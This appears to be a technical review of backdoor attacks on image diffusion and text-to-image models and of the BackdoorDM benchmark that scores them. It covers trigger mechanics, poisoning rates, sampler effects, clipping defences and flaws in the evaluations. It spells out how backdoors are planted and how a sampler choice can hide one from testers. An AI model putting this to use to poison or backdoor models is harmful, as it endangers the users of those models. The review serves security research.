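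The judge's errors matter more if it is less accurate for one attack than for another. Suppose that EvilEdit and the DreamBooth attack both produced a cat in 61.1 per cent of images, and that GPT-4o recognised every cat from EvilEdit but only 84 per cent of those from DreamBooth. With no false positives, the measured rates would be 61.1 and 51.3 per cent, the same as those Lin and colleagues report. There is some reason to suspect such a difference, because the DreamBooth attack damaged image quality much more, and cats are harder to recognise in damaged images. People could check this by labelling about 200 images from each attack. If GPT-4o agreed with them on 95 per cent of the images from an attack, the margin of error on that figure would be about 3 points.

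The same judge would measure rare false activations poorly. If a backdoor turned 0.1 per cent of ordinary images into the target, the judge would report about 5.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a clean model. Telling these rates apart would take several hundred thousand images from each model.

Having people check the images that the judge flags would take much less work. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, the judge would flag about 510, which a person could look through in about an hour. Nine or ten of those would show the target. The false positives would take some time to check but would not distort the result.

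A judge's mistakes can also affect the scores of detectors. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in text-to-image models, notes that triggers don't always work, so it uses a vision-language model to check whether each triggered image shows the intended effect. It then treats the model's answers as the correct labels in its evaluation. If the model misses a successful attack, the evaluation may count a detector's correct flag as an error.

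### What happens when the judge changes

GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so if OpenAI changes or withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly, even with the original images. Lin and colleagues could replace GPT-4o with a newer model, but the old and new scores would come from different judges.

*GenOlympiad* suggests how much changing the judge might affect scores. It replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 and compared the results on the same 365 questions. Each pair of judges agreed on between 96.7 and 97.6 per cent of them. If two judges disagree on 3.3 per cent of images, replacing one with the other can change an ASR by at most 3.3 points. Such a change would not close the gap between EvilEdit and the DreamBooth attack. But the comparison kept the rest of *GenOlympiad*'s scoring method, and judges that receive only a plain question may differ more.

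Replacing one AI judge with another can't reveal mistakes that both make, so close agreement between them doesn't show that they are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the human majority on 17 of the 365 questions but with GPT-5.6 on about 12, so on at least five questions both models gave the same answer and the human majority gave the other.

Keeping the same judge forever can also cause problems, because it may become less accurate as image generators change. *GenEval* (2023), a widely used benchmark, checks images with an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture. In the original study, the detector agreed with people 83 per cent of the time, close to the 88 per cent agreement between pairs of people. Image generators have changed a great deal since then. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow complicated prompts, used GPT-5.5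 to check images that the detector had failed, and some of them turned out to match their prompts.

That audit covered only images that had failed, so it could find correct images that the detector rejected but not wrong images that it accepted. We therefore can't tell from it whether the detector's overall scores are too low. The audit still shows that a judge that worked well on images from 2023 may need retesting on newer ones.

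The best protection is to use a judge that anyone can download and keep. *GenEval 2*, the successor to *GenEval*, uses the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains image generators to follow prompts better, also reports scores from a second open model that answers the same questions. A large gap between the two scores means that a result depends on the judge.

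Open judges don't seem less accurate than closed ones. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, compared the open model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with five people on 200 images. Both models scored above 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen matched or beat GPT-5.4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge in *UniGenBench++* but also trained one that others can run on their own computers. That judge agreed with people more often than the same model did before training.

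Other papers on backdoors already use judges that run locally. *Tuning Just Enough* uses BLIP-VQA, an older open model that answers questions about images, to check whether the target is present, and a fine-tuned version of CLIP to recognise styles. Anyone with the images can repeat that scoring. But its questions differ from BackdoorDM's, so the success rates still aren't comparable. If researchers published their triggered images, others could score every attack with the same judge and questions.

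### How far the benchmark's results extend

BackdoorDM's main test of object replacement uses a single pair, dog to cat. This swap is rather easy because dogs and cats are similar in size and shape and appear in many of the same places, so a model can replace one with the other without changing much of the scene. Replacing a car with a backpack might lower both ASR and PSR, although the two would be easier for a judge to tell apart. The ranking of the five attacks could also change, since some may depend more than others on how similar the original object and the target are.

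The models are also old. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and some results changed drastically even between it and version 2.0. The DreamBooth attack's success rate fell from 51.3 to 4.4 per cent, while EvilEdit's fell only from 61.1 to 52.6 per cent. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are therefore a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on current models, many of which have a different kind of denoising network and more than one text encoder.

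Lin and colleagues list a single random seed, 35, in their set-up. Generating 1,000 images measures how much the results vary between images from one copy of the backdoored model. If someone planted the same backdoor again with another seed, the success rate might change by more than the 3-point margin of error. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the training several times before treating a small difference between attacks as evidence that one is better.

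One table also seems to contain a mistake. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, BadT2I's patch attack and the Textual Inversion attack both have an ASR of 67.7 per cent and a PSR of 67.09 per cent. The attacks use different methods and have different targets, and their scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ widely, so at least one pair of numbers is probably a copying error. Neither result is safe to cite until someone reruns the two tests or checks the original logs.

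## How do BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion compare?

BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion each train a diffusion model to turn ordinary noise into ordinary pictures, and noise that contains a trigger into the attacker's target picture. All three can produce near-perfect copies of the target, but their published errors differ by factors of thousands, largely because the tests used different samplers, poisoning rates and lengths of training.

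### How each attack changes the forward process

In normal training, the forward process mixes a picture with noise, and the network learns to estimate the noise. The attacks add a second mixture for the poisoned examples, which contains the target picture y, the noise ε and the trigger. In BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues use

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) · r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here r is an ordinary training picture with the trigger stamped on it. As t grows, r gradually replaces the target, so the process ends in noise of the usual strength centred on r instead of zero. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds only the trigger to the starting noise. This should still work because the trigger stayed the same during training while the picture behind it varied.

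*TrojDiff* changes the strength of the noise as well as its centre:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (μ + γ · ε)

This process ends in noise with mean μ and variance γ², where μ is a faded copy of the trigger and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With the Hello Kitty trigger, γ is 0.6, so the final mixture is the Hello Kitty picture at 40 per cent of its normal strength plus noise at 60 per cent. The scaling is meant to keep the triggered input within roughly the same range of values as ordinary input.

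The trigger also enters the mixture sooner in TrojDiff, as these weights for the standard DDPM schedule show.

| Step t | Weight of the target, both attacks | Weight of r in BadDiffusion | Weight of μ in TrojDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

VillanDiffusion replaces these fixed weights with three functions of time:

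x′_t = α̂(t) · y + ρ̂(t) · r + β̂(t) · ε

BadDiffusion is the special case in which the functions are √ᾱ_t, 1 − √ᾱ_t and √(1 − ᾱ_t). Other functions cover other kinds of diffusion model, such as score-based models, in which the weight of the picture stays constant while the noise grows until it hides the picture. VillanDiffusion also extends the attack to models that work in a compressed space and to text prompts. TrojDiff doesn't quite fit the formula, which has no equivalent of γ.

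### What removes the trigger

During generation, the trigger has to disappear from the image along with the noise. In BadDiffusion, the network takes care of this. For a poisoned example, the correct answer in training is the noise plus a share of r:

ε + c_t · r, where c_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

Because α_t is always close to 1, c_t is about half of √(1 − ᾱ_t). An unmodified sampler subtracts whatever the network outputs, so it gradually removes the trigger.

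In TrojDiff, the network learns to output only the noise, and the sampler removes the trigger. At each step, the attacker's version of the sampler estimates the finished picture as

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (μ + γ · ε_θ(x_t, t))] / √ᾱ_t

TrojDiff needs the modified sampling software mentioned earlier because an ordinary sampler uses neither μ nor γ. It therefore requires an attacker with much more control than the other two attacks do. Someone who can change the sampling software that much could make it return the target picture without a backdoor in the network.

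TrojDiff's scores measure a network together with a custom sampler, while BadDiffusion's measure a network that has to work with standard software, so a low error is easier to achieve with TrojDiff. The TrojDiff attack could still make sense if the attacker personally runs the triggered inputs, and *TrojDiff* assumes that the user runs the ordinary sampler.

### Results in the original papers

Chou and colleagues planted BadDiffusion by fine-tuning a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They tried two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets each, and averaged most results over three runs. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the mean squared error (MSE) was between 0.0026 and 0.0095 for all ten trigger-target pairs, compared with between 0.106 and 0.338 for a model without a backdoor. On celebrity faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger and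 a cat as the target, the MSE was 0.0033 at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent and 0.000017 at 50 per cent.

The backdoors did not seem to harm the ordinary images. At a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the FID on CIFAR-10 was between 7.4 and 11.0, compared with 14.8 for the original model (lower is better). The extra training could explain this improvement. To check, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model for 50 epochs, but they give its FID as 28.59 and describe this as better than the original's 14.83. The sentence would make sense if 28.59 were a misprint for 8.59. In that case, the extra training accounts for essentially all of the improvement, and the backdoor has little effect on FID at this rate.

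The comparison in *TrojDiff* is clearer because its tables include a clean model with the same fine-tuning. The attack used 100,000 training steps, 10,000 triggered images and 50,000 ordinary ones. The results below use a single target image, Mickey Mouse. The first number in each pair is for the Hello Kitty trigger and the second is for a white square.

| Dataset and sampler | FID, clean fine-tuned model | FID, backdoored model | MSE |
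|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 4.60 | 4.59 / 4.63 | 0.000010 / 0.000015 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 4.25 | 4.47 / 4.31 | 0.000022 / 0.000058 |
| CelebA, DDPM | 5.88 | 5.62 / 5.98 | 0.000010 / 0.00027 |
| CelebA, DDIM | 6.29 | 5.93 / 6.87 | 0.00011 / 0.00060 |

TrojDiff raised FID by at most 0.6 over the fine-tuned baseline and sometimes lowered it. On CIFAR-10 with DDPM, the damage would have looked much worse in a comparison with the original model, which had an FID of 3.18. TrojDiff's FIDs are lower than BadDiffusion's partly because they were computed from five times as many images, so they don't show that TrojDiff does less damage.

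For VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the same public CIFAR-10 model for 100 epochs and tested seven samplers in nine configurations. A poisoning rate of about 10 per cent was enough for the attack to succeed. With a hat as the target, FID stayed below the clean model's at poisoning rates under 70 per cent and was only about 10 per cent above it at 90 per cent. On larger celebrity-face images, the attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, but FID rose by 25 to 85 per cent even after 1,500 epochs. Chou and colleagues also found that the attack worked on latent diffusion and score-based models, but they ran those tests only once.

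### How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Poisoning 5 per cent of the data seems insufficient for BadDiffusion, although Chou and colleagues conclude that it is enough in most of their settings. At that rate, the MSE was still 30 to 68 per cent of the clean model's, compared with 1 to 6 per cent when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned. If every output were either a perfect copy or a complete miss, the attack at 5 per cent would have failed about half the time.

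The number of training epochs also matters, because a network that trains for longer is shown each poisoned example more often. Multiplying the poisoning rate by the 50,000 training pictures and the number of epochs gives the total number of poisoned examples shown, counting repeats. The table gives this total for the grey box trigger and the hat target.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Poisoned examples seen | MSE |
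|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 50 | 125,000 | 0.158 |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.0071 |
| 10% | 50 | 250,000 | 0.0070 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.00001 |
| 5% | 400, from scratch | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |

The total predicts the error fairly well, and certainly better than the poisoning rate alone. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the attack mostly fails after 50 epochs but works almost perfectly after 400. However, the 400-epoch model was trained from scratch and had a worse FID (18.0 against 8.5). The percentage of poisoned data an attack needs therefore means little without the length of training.

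The error also drops by a factor of several thousand between 100,000 and 500,000 poisoned examples, so small differences in training can have a large effect in this range. Repeated runs vary too. For the hat target at a poison rate of 5 per cent after 50 epochs, Chou and colleagues report an MSE of 0.158 in one table and 0.0735 in another.

At high poisoning rates, the risk shifts to the quality of ordinary generated images, because BadDiffusion converts clean training images into poisoned ones. At a 90 per cent rate, only 5,000 clean images remain. The effect depends on the trigger. At that rate, FID was between 12 and 55 with the grey box but stayed below 8 for all five targets with the stop sign. Chou and colleagues suggest that simple triggers may make training collapse more easily.

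### Why the sampler matters so much

Samplers that add fresh noise at every step, such as DDPM, follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), while those that add none, such as DPM-Solver, UniPC and DDIM in its usual form, follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE).

At each step, an SDE sampler subtracts about twice as much of the network's output as an ODE sampler, then adds fresh noise. At step 500, for example, DDPM (an SDE sampler) subtracts about 0.0105 times the output, while DDIM (an ODE sampler) subtracts about 0.0052 times the output if it skips no steps. For ordinary pictures, the two methods give similar results because the fresh noise makes up for the extra noise that DDPM removed.

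But the fresh noise contains no trigger, so it doesn't replace the extra trigger that DDPM removes. If a network outputs the right amount of trigger for DDPM, an ODE sampler removes the trigger at only half the necessary speed, and the image leaves the path that the network learned to follow. BadDiffusion has this problem because its c_t is right for DDPM.

VillanDiffusion corrects this with a setting called ζ (zeta), which the attacker chooses before training. It multiplies the trigger's share of the network's output by

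2 / (1 + ζ)

For SDE samplers, ζ is 1, so the factor is 1 and the attack is the same as BadDiffusion on a DDPM model. For ODE samplers, ζ is 0 and the factor is 2.

An appendix to the BadDiffusion paper already contained evidence of the problem. Chou and colleagues ran their models with three fast samplers, using 50 steps for DDIM and 20 for the other two. The poisoning rate was 10 per cent, and a stop sign was both trigger and target.

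| Sampler | MSE from the target | FID, backdoored model | FID, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.0095 | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| DDIM | 0.128 | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| DPM-Solver | 0.130 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| DPM-Solver++ | 0.131 | 10.2 | 13.1 |

A clean model scored an MSE of 0.148 on this target with DDPM, so the backdoor had almost stopped working with the fast samplers. With another target, the MSE was between 0.113 and 0.114, slightly worse than the clean model's 0.106. Yet the FID was better than the clean model's with every sampler, so FID can't be used to detect that a change of sampler has disabled a backdoor.

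A tester who needs 10,000 images would likely choose a fast sampler such as DDIM. With DDIM, the tester could try the exact trigger on a BadDiffusion model and wrongly conclude that it had no backdoor. A user who later ran the same model with DDPM would still be at risk.

The VillanDiffusion paper compares BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion on ODE samplers and finds that BadDiffusion does much worse, while VillanDiffusion can work very well. The UniPC sampler's MSE of 0.000130, mentioned earlier, comes from this paper. The DDPM score beside it, 0.000235, comes from a BadDiffusion model because Chou and colleagues reused their older DDPM results. The older models were also trained for only 50 epochs instead of 100. The paper's charts therefore don't show how one backdoored model performs with different samplers.

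The theory predicts that a model trained with ζ set to 0 would fail with DDPM, because DDPM would remove the trigger twice as fast as it should. If so, VillanDiffusion can attack either family of samplers, but the attacker has to guess which one the victim will use. The method works with many samplers, as claimed, but probably no single model it produces does.

One sentence in the paper contradicts this account, probably because Chou and colleagues swapped two values by mistake. They varied the amount of fresh noise in DDIM with a setting called η (eta), where 0 means none and 1 means about as much as DDPM. They write that BadDiffusion performs badly when η is 1 and well when η is 0. Their own equations imply the opposite. The failure with DDIM in the table above also suggests this, provided they used DDIM's usual setting of 0.

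TrojDiff avoids the problem because its attacker adapts the sampler. *TrojDiff* gives separate sampling procedures for DDPM and DDIM, and both remove the right amount of trigger. With the horse class as the target, the attack's success rate averaged 87.3 per cent and barely changed as η varied from 0 to 1. This robustness comes from the custom sampler, so it shouldn't be counted as an advantage of the backdoored network.

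The effect of clipping, a simple defence, also depends on the sampler. BadDiffusion tested it by limiting the estimate of the final image to the normal pixel range, −1 to 1, at every step. With the hat as target and a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, this raised the MSE from 0.000012 to 0.109 and left FID almost unchanged at 8.9. VillanDiffusion later found that with most ODE samplers, clipping ruined the ordinary images and usually left the backdoor working.

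The two papers may have tested slightly different defences. The later paper describes clipping the noisy image itself, where about a third of the values normally lie outside −1 to 1 at the start of sampling. Clipping them would damage the images whether or not the model had a backdoor.

### The attacks in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a cat as the target. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion used a grey box as the trigger, and TrojDiff used Hello Kitty. Each cell gives the MSE, then the FID.

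| Poisoning rate | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 / 18.21 | 0.07 / 19.71 | 0.03 / 13.50 |
| 30% | 0.000026 / 18.46 | 0.07 / 19.81 | 0.000016 / 13.18 |
| 50% | 0.0000045 / 19.27 | 0.07 / 19.68 | 0.0000029 / 14.43 |
| 70% | 0.0000031 / 20.95 | 0.07 / 19.82 | 0.0000021 / 15.80 |
| 90% | 0.0000025 / 26.54 | 0.07 / 19.28 | 0.0000020 / 21.36 |

The benchmark's main table uses the 10 per cent row, which is the least reliable basis for a ranking. The error is still falling steeply at that rate, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 could easily come from chance or a small difference in training. By 30 per cent, the order of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion has reversed.

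Above a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, the MSE still improves, but not visibly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.0000045 already means an almost exact copy. Meanwhile, BadDiffusion's FID worsens by more than seven points between 50 and 90 per cent. An attacker would have little reason to go much beyond 30 per cent in this set-up.

VillanDiffusion's FID is 4.7 to 5.3 points better than BadDiffusion's at every poisoning rate, even though both scores change a great deal across rates. If VillanDiffusion's attack did less damage, the gap should grow with the poisoning rate. A constant gap more likely comes from something else in the set-up, such as the training settings or the number of sampling steps.

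### Did the benchmark use VillanDiffusion's ODE setting?

Lin and colleagues also tested the attacks with different samplers. BadDiffusion produced the target much less accurately with DDIM, as the theory predicts. But VillanDiffusion also got notably worse with the ODE samplers DPM-Solver, UniPC and Heun's method, although its ordinary images hardly changed. This appears to contradict the main claim of the VillanDiffusion paper.

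The most likely explanation is that they trained VillanDiffusion with ζ set to 1, the setting for SDE samplers. In the main tests, which apparently used the DDPM sampler, the model copied the target almost perfectly at higher poisoning rates, but it failed when they switched to ODE samplers. A model trained with ζ set to 0 should have shown the opposite pattern.

VillanDiffusion is the same method as BadDiffusion when ζ is set to 1 on a DDPM model. Consistent with this, the two had very similar errors at every poisoning rate in the benchmark and took almost the same time to run, 4,018 and 4,033 seconds.

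If this explanation is right, the benchmark has tested BadDiffusion twice and has not yet tested what is new in VillanDiffusion. Its result would be consistent with the original paper, because the model would have been trained for the wrong family of samplers. Retraining with ζ set to 0 and rerunning the same samplers could settle the question. Until then, the drop is weak evidence that VillanDiffusion is unreliable with fast samplers.

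### Why is TrojDiff's error so high in the benchmark?

In its main results, *TrojDiff* reports an MSE of at most 0.0006 for a fixed target, and about 0.00001 on CIFAR-10 with DDPM. Lin and colleagues report 0.07, thousands of times more. They used a different target picture, but that can't explain a gap this large.

A shortage of poisoned data can't explain TrojDiff's high MSE either, because the MSE stays at 0.07 when the poisoning rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that TrojDiff is stable because it adds poisoned examples to the training set instead of replacing clean ones. That is a good explanation for the steady FID, since the network always sees all 50,000 clean pictures, but it doesn't explain the high MSE.

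Short training is a more serious possibility, though an unlikely one because the benchmark's TrojDiff run took 23 hours. *TrojDiff* reports that when the target was the horse class, the attack's success rate was 0% after 20,000 steps and 85.9% after 50,000. At a batch size of 128, 50 epochs of CIFAR-10 are about 19,500 steps, so enough training for BadDiffusion could be too little for TrojDiff.

A constant error suggests a mismatch unrelated to how well the network learned. If the benchmark ran TrojDiff with an ordinary sampler, nothing would remove the trigger, and the outputs would be wrong at every poisoning rate. Scoring against a different target image from the one used in training would have a similar effect.

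The scale of the pixel values is another possible explanation. If the TrojDiff part of the code measured errors on the 0 to 255 scale, 0.07 would equal about 0.000001 on the 0 to 1 scale. The outputs would then be near-perfect copies, and the score would stay constant because there was nothing left to improve. An error of 0.07 could therefore be either obvious or invisible, depending on the scale. The benchmark's TrojDiff score is not safe to use in a ranking until someone checks which it is by looking at a few of the triggered images.

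### Are the running times comparable?

TrojDiff took 83,197 seconds in the benchmark, about 21 times as long as BadDiffusion. Running time depends on how long the tester decides to train, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that TrojDiff needs far more computation.

In the original papers, TrojDiff trains for 100,000 steps with 128 pictures per step, or 256 epochs, while BadDiffusion trains for 50 epochs. Each TrojDiff step also processes a second batch of target pictures, nearly as large as the first, so TrojDiff processes about ten times as many pictures as BadDiffusion in total.

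A similar imbalance in epochs would account for most of the gap in the benchmark. For example, if Lin and colleagues trained TrojDiff for 500 epochs and BadDiffusion for 50, each TrojDiff epoch would take only about twice as long as a BadDiffusion epoch, and the second batch could explain that difference. Training both attacks for the same number of epochs would not be entirely fair either, because TrojDiff seems to need more.

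A better comparison would measure how many epochs each attack needs to reach the same error, such as an MSE of 0.001. In the BadDiffusion tests with the hat target and a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, reaching that error took between 20 and 30 epochs. TrojDiff's reported MSE in the benchmark never fell below 0.07, so there is no equivalent figure for it.

Training length may also affect the benchmark's results on larger pictures. With celebrity faces and a poisoning rate of 50 per cent, Lin and colleagues found an MSE of 0.26 for BadDiffusion and 0.35 for VillanDiffusion, so both attacks largely failed. They trained for 50 epochs and suggest that training for longer might help. Chou and colleagues trained for 100 epochs in their own test and achieved an MSE of 0.000017.

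BadDiffusion's FID suggests that the number of epochs isn't the whole explanation. It was 57.4 in the benchmark, while the public model that Chou and colleagues started from had an FID of 8.4. If a good model is fine-tuned only briefly, its ordinary images should stay good. The benchmark's model may have been trained from scratch or with unsuitable settings.

### Later attacks

Several newer attacks aim for less noticeable triggers or lower poisoning rates. InviBackdoor (Li, Ma and Cheng, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, 2024) had the worst scores of the noise-triggered attacks in BackdoorDM, with an MSE of 0.095 and an FID of 58.2 at a 10 per cent poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues conclude that invisible triggers need more work. But when they later applied a defence that fine-tunes the model, the FID fell by 39 points and the MSE did not change, so most of the damage to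 ordinary images was repairable and better training might have avoided it.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses a trigger that people can't easily see. The paper reports a higher attack success rate than earlier attacks at low poisoning rates, with a similar FID.

TooBad, the June 2026 attack by Truong and Le, has the lowest poisoning rate. They report a success rate of over 85 per cent with 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, which would be 250 images in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. BadDiffusion was still unreliable after 50 epochs with 5 per cent poisoned. Longer training can make up for less poisoned data, so a fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of training steps and run each with the sampler it was designed for.

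## How do attacks on text-to-image models compare?

Attacks with text triggers change different parts of a model, and no attack is best on every measure. In BackdoorDM's main test, where the attacks try to turn dogs into cats, Rickrolling produces a cat most often, while EvilEdit preserves far more of the scene and takes 17 seconds. Several attacks become much weaker on another version of Stable Diffusion.

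### What each attack changes

Rickrolling, the text-encoder attack by Struppek and colleagues described earlier, also trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged.

BadT2I retrains the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The network learns to remove noise for a prompt containing the trigger as it would for a prompt describing the target. An extra term in the training objective keeps the network's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

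In a personalization attack, the attacker trains Textual Inversion or DreamBooth on a few mislabeled pictures, for example pictures of a cat labeled with a phrase that should mean a dog. Textual Inversion stores the learned association in the embedding of a new word, while DreamBooth retrains the denoising network.

EvilEdit calculates new cross-attention weights, which turn text embeddings into keys and values. After the edit, the trigger phrase produces nearly the same keys and values as the target. The attack needs no training images because it solves for the weights directly.

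BiBadDiff tampers only with the training data. The attacker adds a pattern to some pictures and gives them the wrong captions, then relies on someone else to train a model on the data.

The text version of VillanDiffusion makes a trigger phrase produce one fixed picture. *Tuning Just Enough* describes it as training small add-on layers in the denoising network, but *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan et al., 2025) lists it as changing all of the denoising network and the text encoder. Because the target is a fixed picture, its results are reported as pixel errors, which can't be compared with the scores of attacks that change the object shown, such as from a dog to a cat.

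### Dogs into cats

Lin and colleagues ran five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this target. GPT-4o judged both ASR and PSR.

| Attack | ASR | PSR | Details kept when the cat appears (estimate) | FID | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% | 3% | 17.7 to 19.3 | Captions, no pictures |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% | 23% | 18.4 | A few pictures |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 87% | 17.7 | None |
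| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% | 50% | 38.3 | A few pictures |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 80% | 17.7 to 19.3 | Pictures with captions |

The estimated column extends to every attack the correction made earlier for Rickrolling's failed images:

(PSR − (1 − ASR) · clean accuracy) / ASR

The correction matters most for DreamBooth. Its PSR is 60 per cent, but nearly half of its images contain no cat, and the successful ones probably keep only about half of the scene.

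EvilEdit does better than DreamBooth and BadT2I on every measure in the table. The choice between EvilEdit, Textual Inversion and Rickrolling depends on what the attacker wants. Rickrolling is the most reliable if the attacker needs only a picture of a cat, no matter which one. EvilEdit is better if the user mustn't notice any other change. However, EvilEdit is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and Chew and colleagues found that it almost never worked on long captions.

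The attacks also differ greatly in running time. EvilEdit took 17 seconds in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues measured 7.5 hours for a single pass of BadT2I through 20,000 training samples, about 1,600 times as long, though on different hardware. They also report 3.2 hours for Rickrolling. That seems too long for an attack that processes only captions, because it would mean a fairly small network took more than half a second per caption. Their test may have included image processing that Rickrolling doesn't need.

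### Why Rickrolling loses the scene

Rickrolling's PSR of 5.5 per cent follows from its target, because Lin and colleagues trained the encoder to treat every triggered prompt as "A photo of a cat". If the user asks for a dog in an overturned umbrella, the denoising network receives a description without the umbrella. An attack that did this perfectly would have a PSR close to zero, so the low score shows that the encoder learned the intended target.

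The benchmark's style test supports this explanation. In this test, Rickrolling still changes only the text encoder, but it adds a black-and-white style to the prompt instead of replacing the whole prompt. Its PSR is 65.9 per cent, so it keeps twelve times as much of the scene as it does when it replaces the prompt.

An attacker can also use Rickrolling to replace a single word. In *Tuning Just Enough*, the target for "a dog on the sofa" is "a cat on the sofa". This version of Rickrolling succeeded 99 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The paper doesn't report PSR, but the triggered images had a CLIP score of 24.20 against the full target prompt. The clean model scored 24.17, presumably when given the target prompt, since it would otherwise have drawn dogs. The backdoored model therefore seems to draw the rest of the prompt, such as the sofa, about as well as the clean model does.

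A fair comparison with EvilEdit would use this version of the attack. The benchmark currently scores all the attacks on how much of the scene remains, even though one is meant to replace the whole scene and the others are meant to replace only the dog.

### Patches and styles

When the target is a patch or a style, the attack can succeed without contradicting the prompt. These are the benchmark's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

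| Attack | Target | ASR | PSR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| BiBadDiff | Patch | 34.1% | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 96.3% | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 91.3% | 90.7% | 84.8% |

The comparison is clearest for BadT2I because Lin and colleagues tested it with all three kinds of target. Its success rate was highest with a patch, followed by a style, and both rates were more than 50 percentage points above its rate for turning dogs into cats. This fits their inference that targets are easier to achieve when they don't conflict with the prompt. Patches and styles are also easier to recognise, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

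The inference doesn't hold for every attack. Replacing the whole scene conflicts with the prompt as much as any target can, yet Rickrolling does it almost every time, probably because it removes the original request before it reaches the denoising network. In BadT2I, the network still receives an embedding that describes a dog and has to learn to override it. A conflict with the prompt should therefore matter mainly for attacks that leave the text encoder intact.

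EvilEdit falls between the other two attacks. The encoder still produces the embedding for "beautiful dog", but the edited weights map it to something close to a cat. Its success rate is also between theirs.

BiBadDiff's poor result is probably due more to the test than to the attack. The original experiments used prompts of the form "A photo of a [class name]", so the model had to connect a few fixed phrases with a few kinds of picture. Lin and colleagues used natural captions, which rarely repeat, so the false association between caption and picture is much harder to learn.

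The model's clean accuracy was 19.5 per cent, while the other attacked models in the table scored about 85 per cent, so something went wrong with the whole model. A user who checked a few ordinary images would reject it. The result is therefore not good evidence that poisoned data alone can't plant a backdoor. That question is important because an attacker who only poisons data needs no access to the training itself. Testing with the original templates as well as with captions would show how much of the damage the prompts caused.

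### What happens on a different backbone

The backbone is the model in which the attacker plants the backdoor. Lin and colleagues repeated their attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a similar design to version 1.5 but a different text encoder and a newly trained denoising network. *Tuning Just Enough* includes a similar test on SDXL, which has two text encoders. All the scores below are attack success rates.

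| Attack and target | SD 1.5, Lin and colleagues | SD 2.0, Lin and colleagues | SD 1.5, *Tuning Just Enough* | SDXL, *Tuning Just Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, object | 96.8% | 83.7% | 99% | 98% |
| Textual Inversion, object | 88.7% | 67.7% (doubtful) | | |
| EvilEdit, object | 61.1% | 52.6% | 100% | 46% |
| DreamBooth, object | 51.3% | 4.4% | 92% | 6% |
| BadT2I, object | 40.3% | 8.3% | | |
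| Rickrolling, style | 96.3% | 95.5% | 98% | 100% |
| BadT2I, style | 91.3% | 89.8% | | |

*Tuning Just Enough* calls its third attack on objects "personalization" without specifying which version. It lists 860 million trained parameters, the size of the whole denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5. That matches DreamBooth rather than Textual Inversion, which trains only an embedding.

The two tests used different judges and prompts, so their absolute success rates differ. EvilEdit scores 61 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one and 100 per cent in the other. But both tests show the same pattern when the backbone changes. Rickrolling remains effective, EvilEdit weakens somewhat and DreamBooth almost stops working. Style attacks are barely affected.

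This doesn't yet show that the newer models resist the attacks. The settings that work on one backbone may be wrong for another, and a few more training steps might restore the backdoor, as longer training did for BadDiffusion. The SDXL attacks also may not have been set up carefully. *Tuning Just Enough* lists the same number of changed parameters for DreamBooth on both backbones, although SDXL's denoising network is about three times as large. EvilEdit's number is also the same on both. These may only be copied table entries, but it is worth checking that both attacks changed all the layers they were supposed to.

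BadT2I's results are the most informative about how the target affects an attack. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, its style attack lost 1.5 points, while its object attack fell to about a fifth of its former rate. If the network had trained too little to learn the trigger, both should have dropped sharply. It seems to have learned the trigger but not how to override the word "dog", which fits the explanation that the object attack fails because its target conflicts with the prompt.

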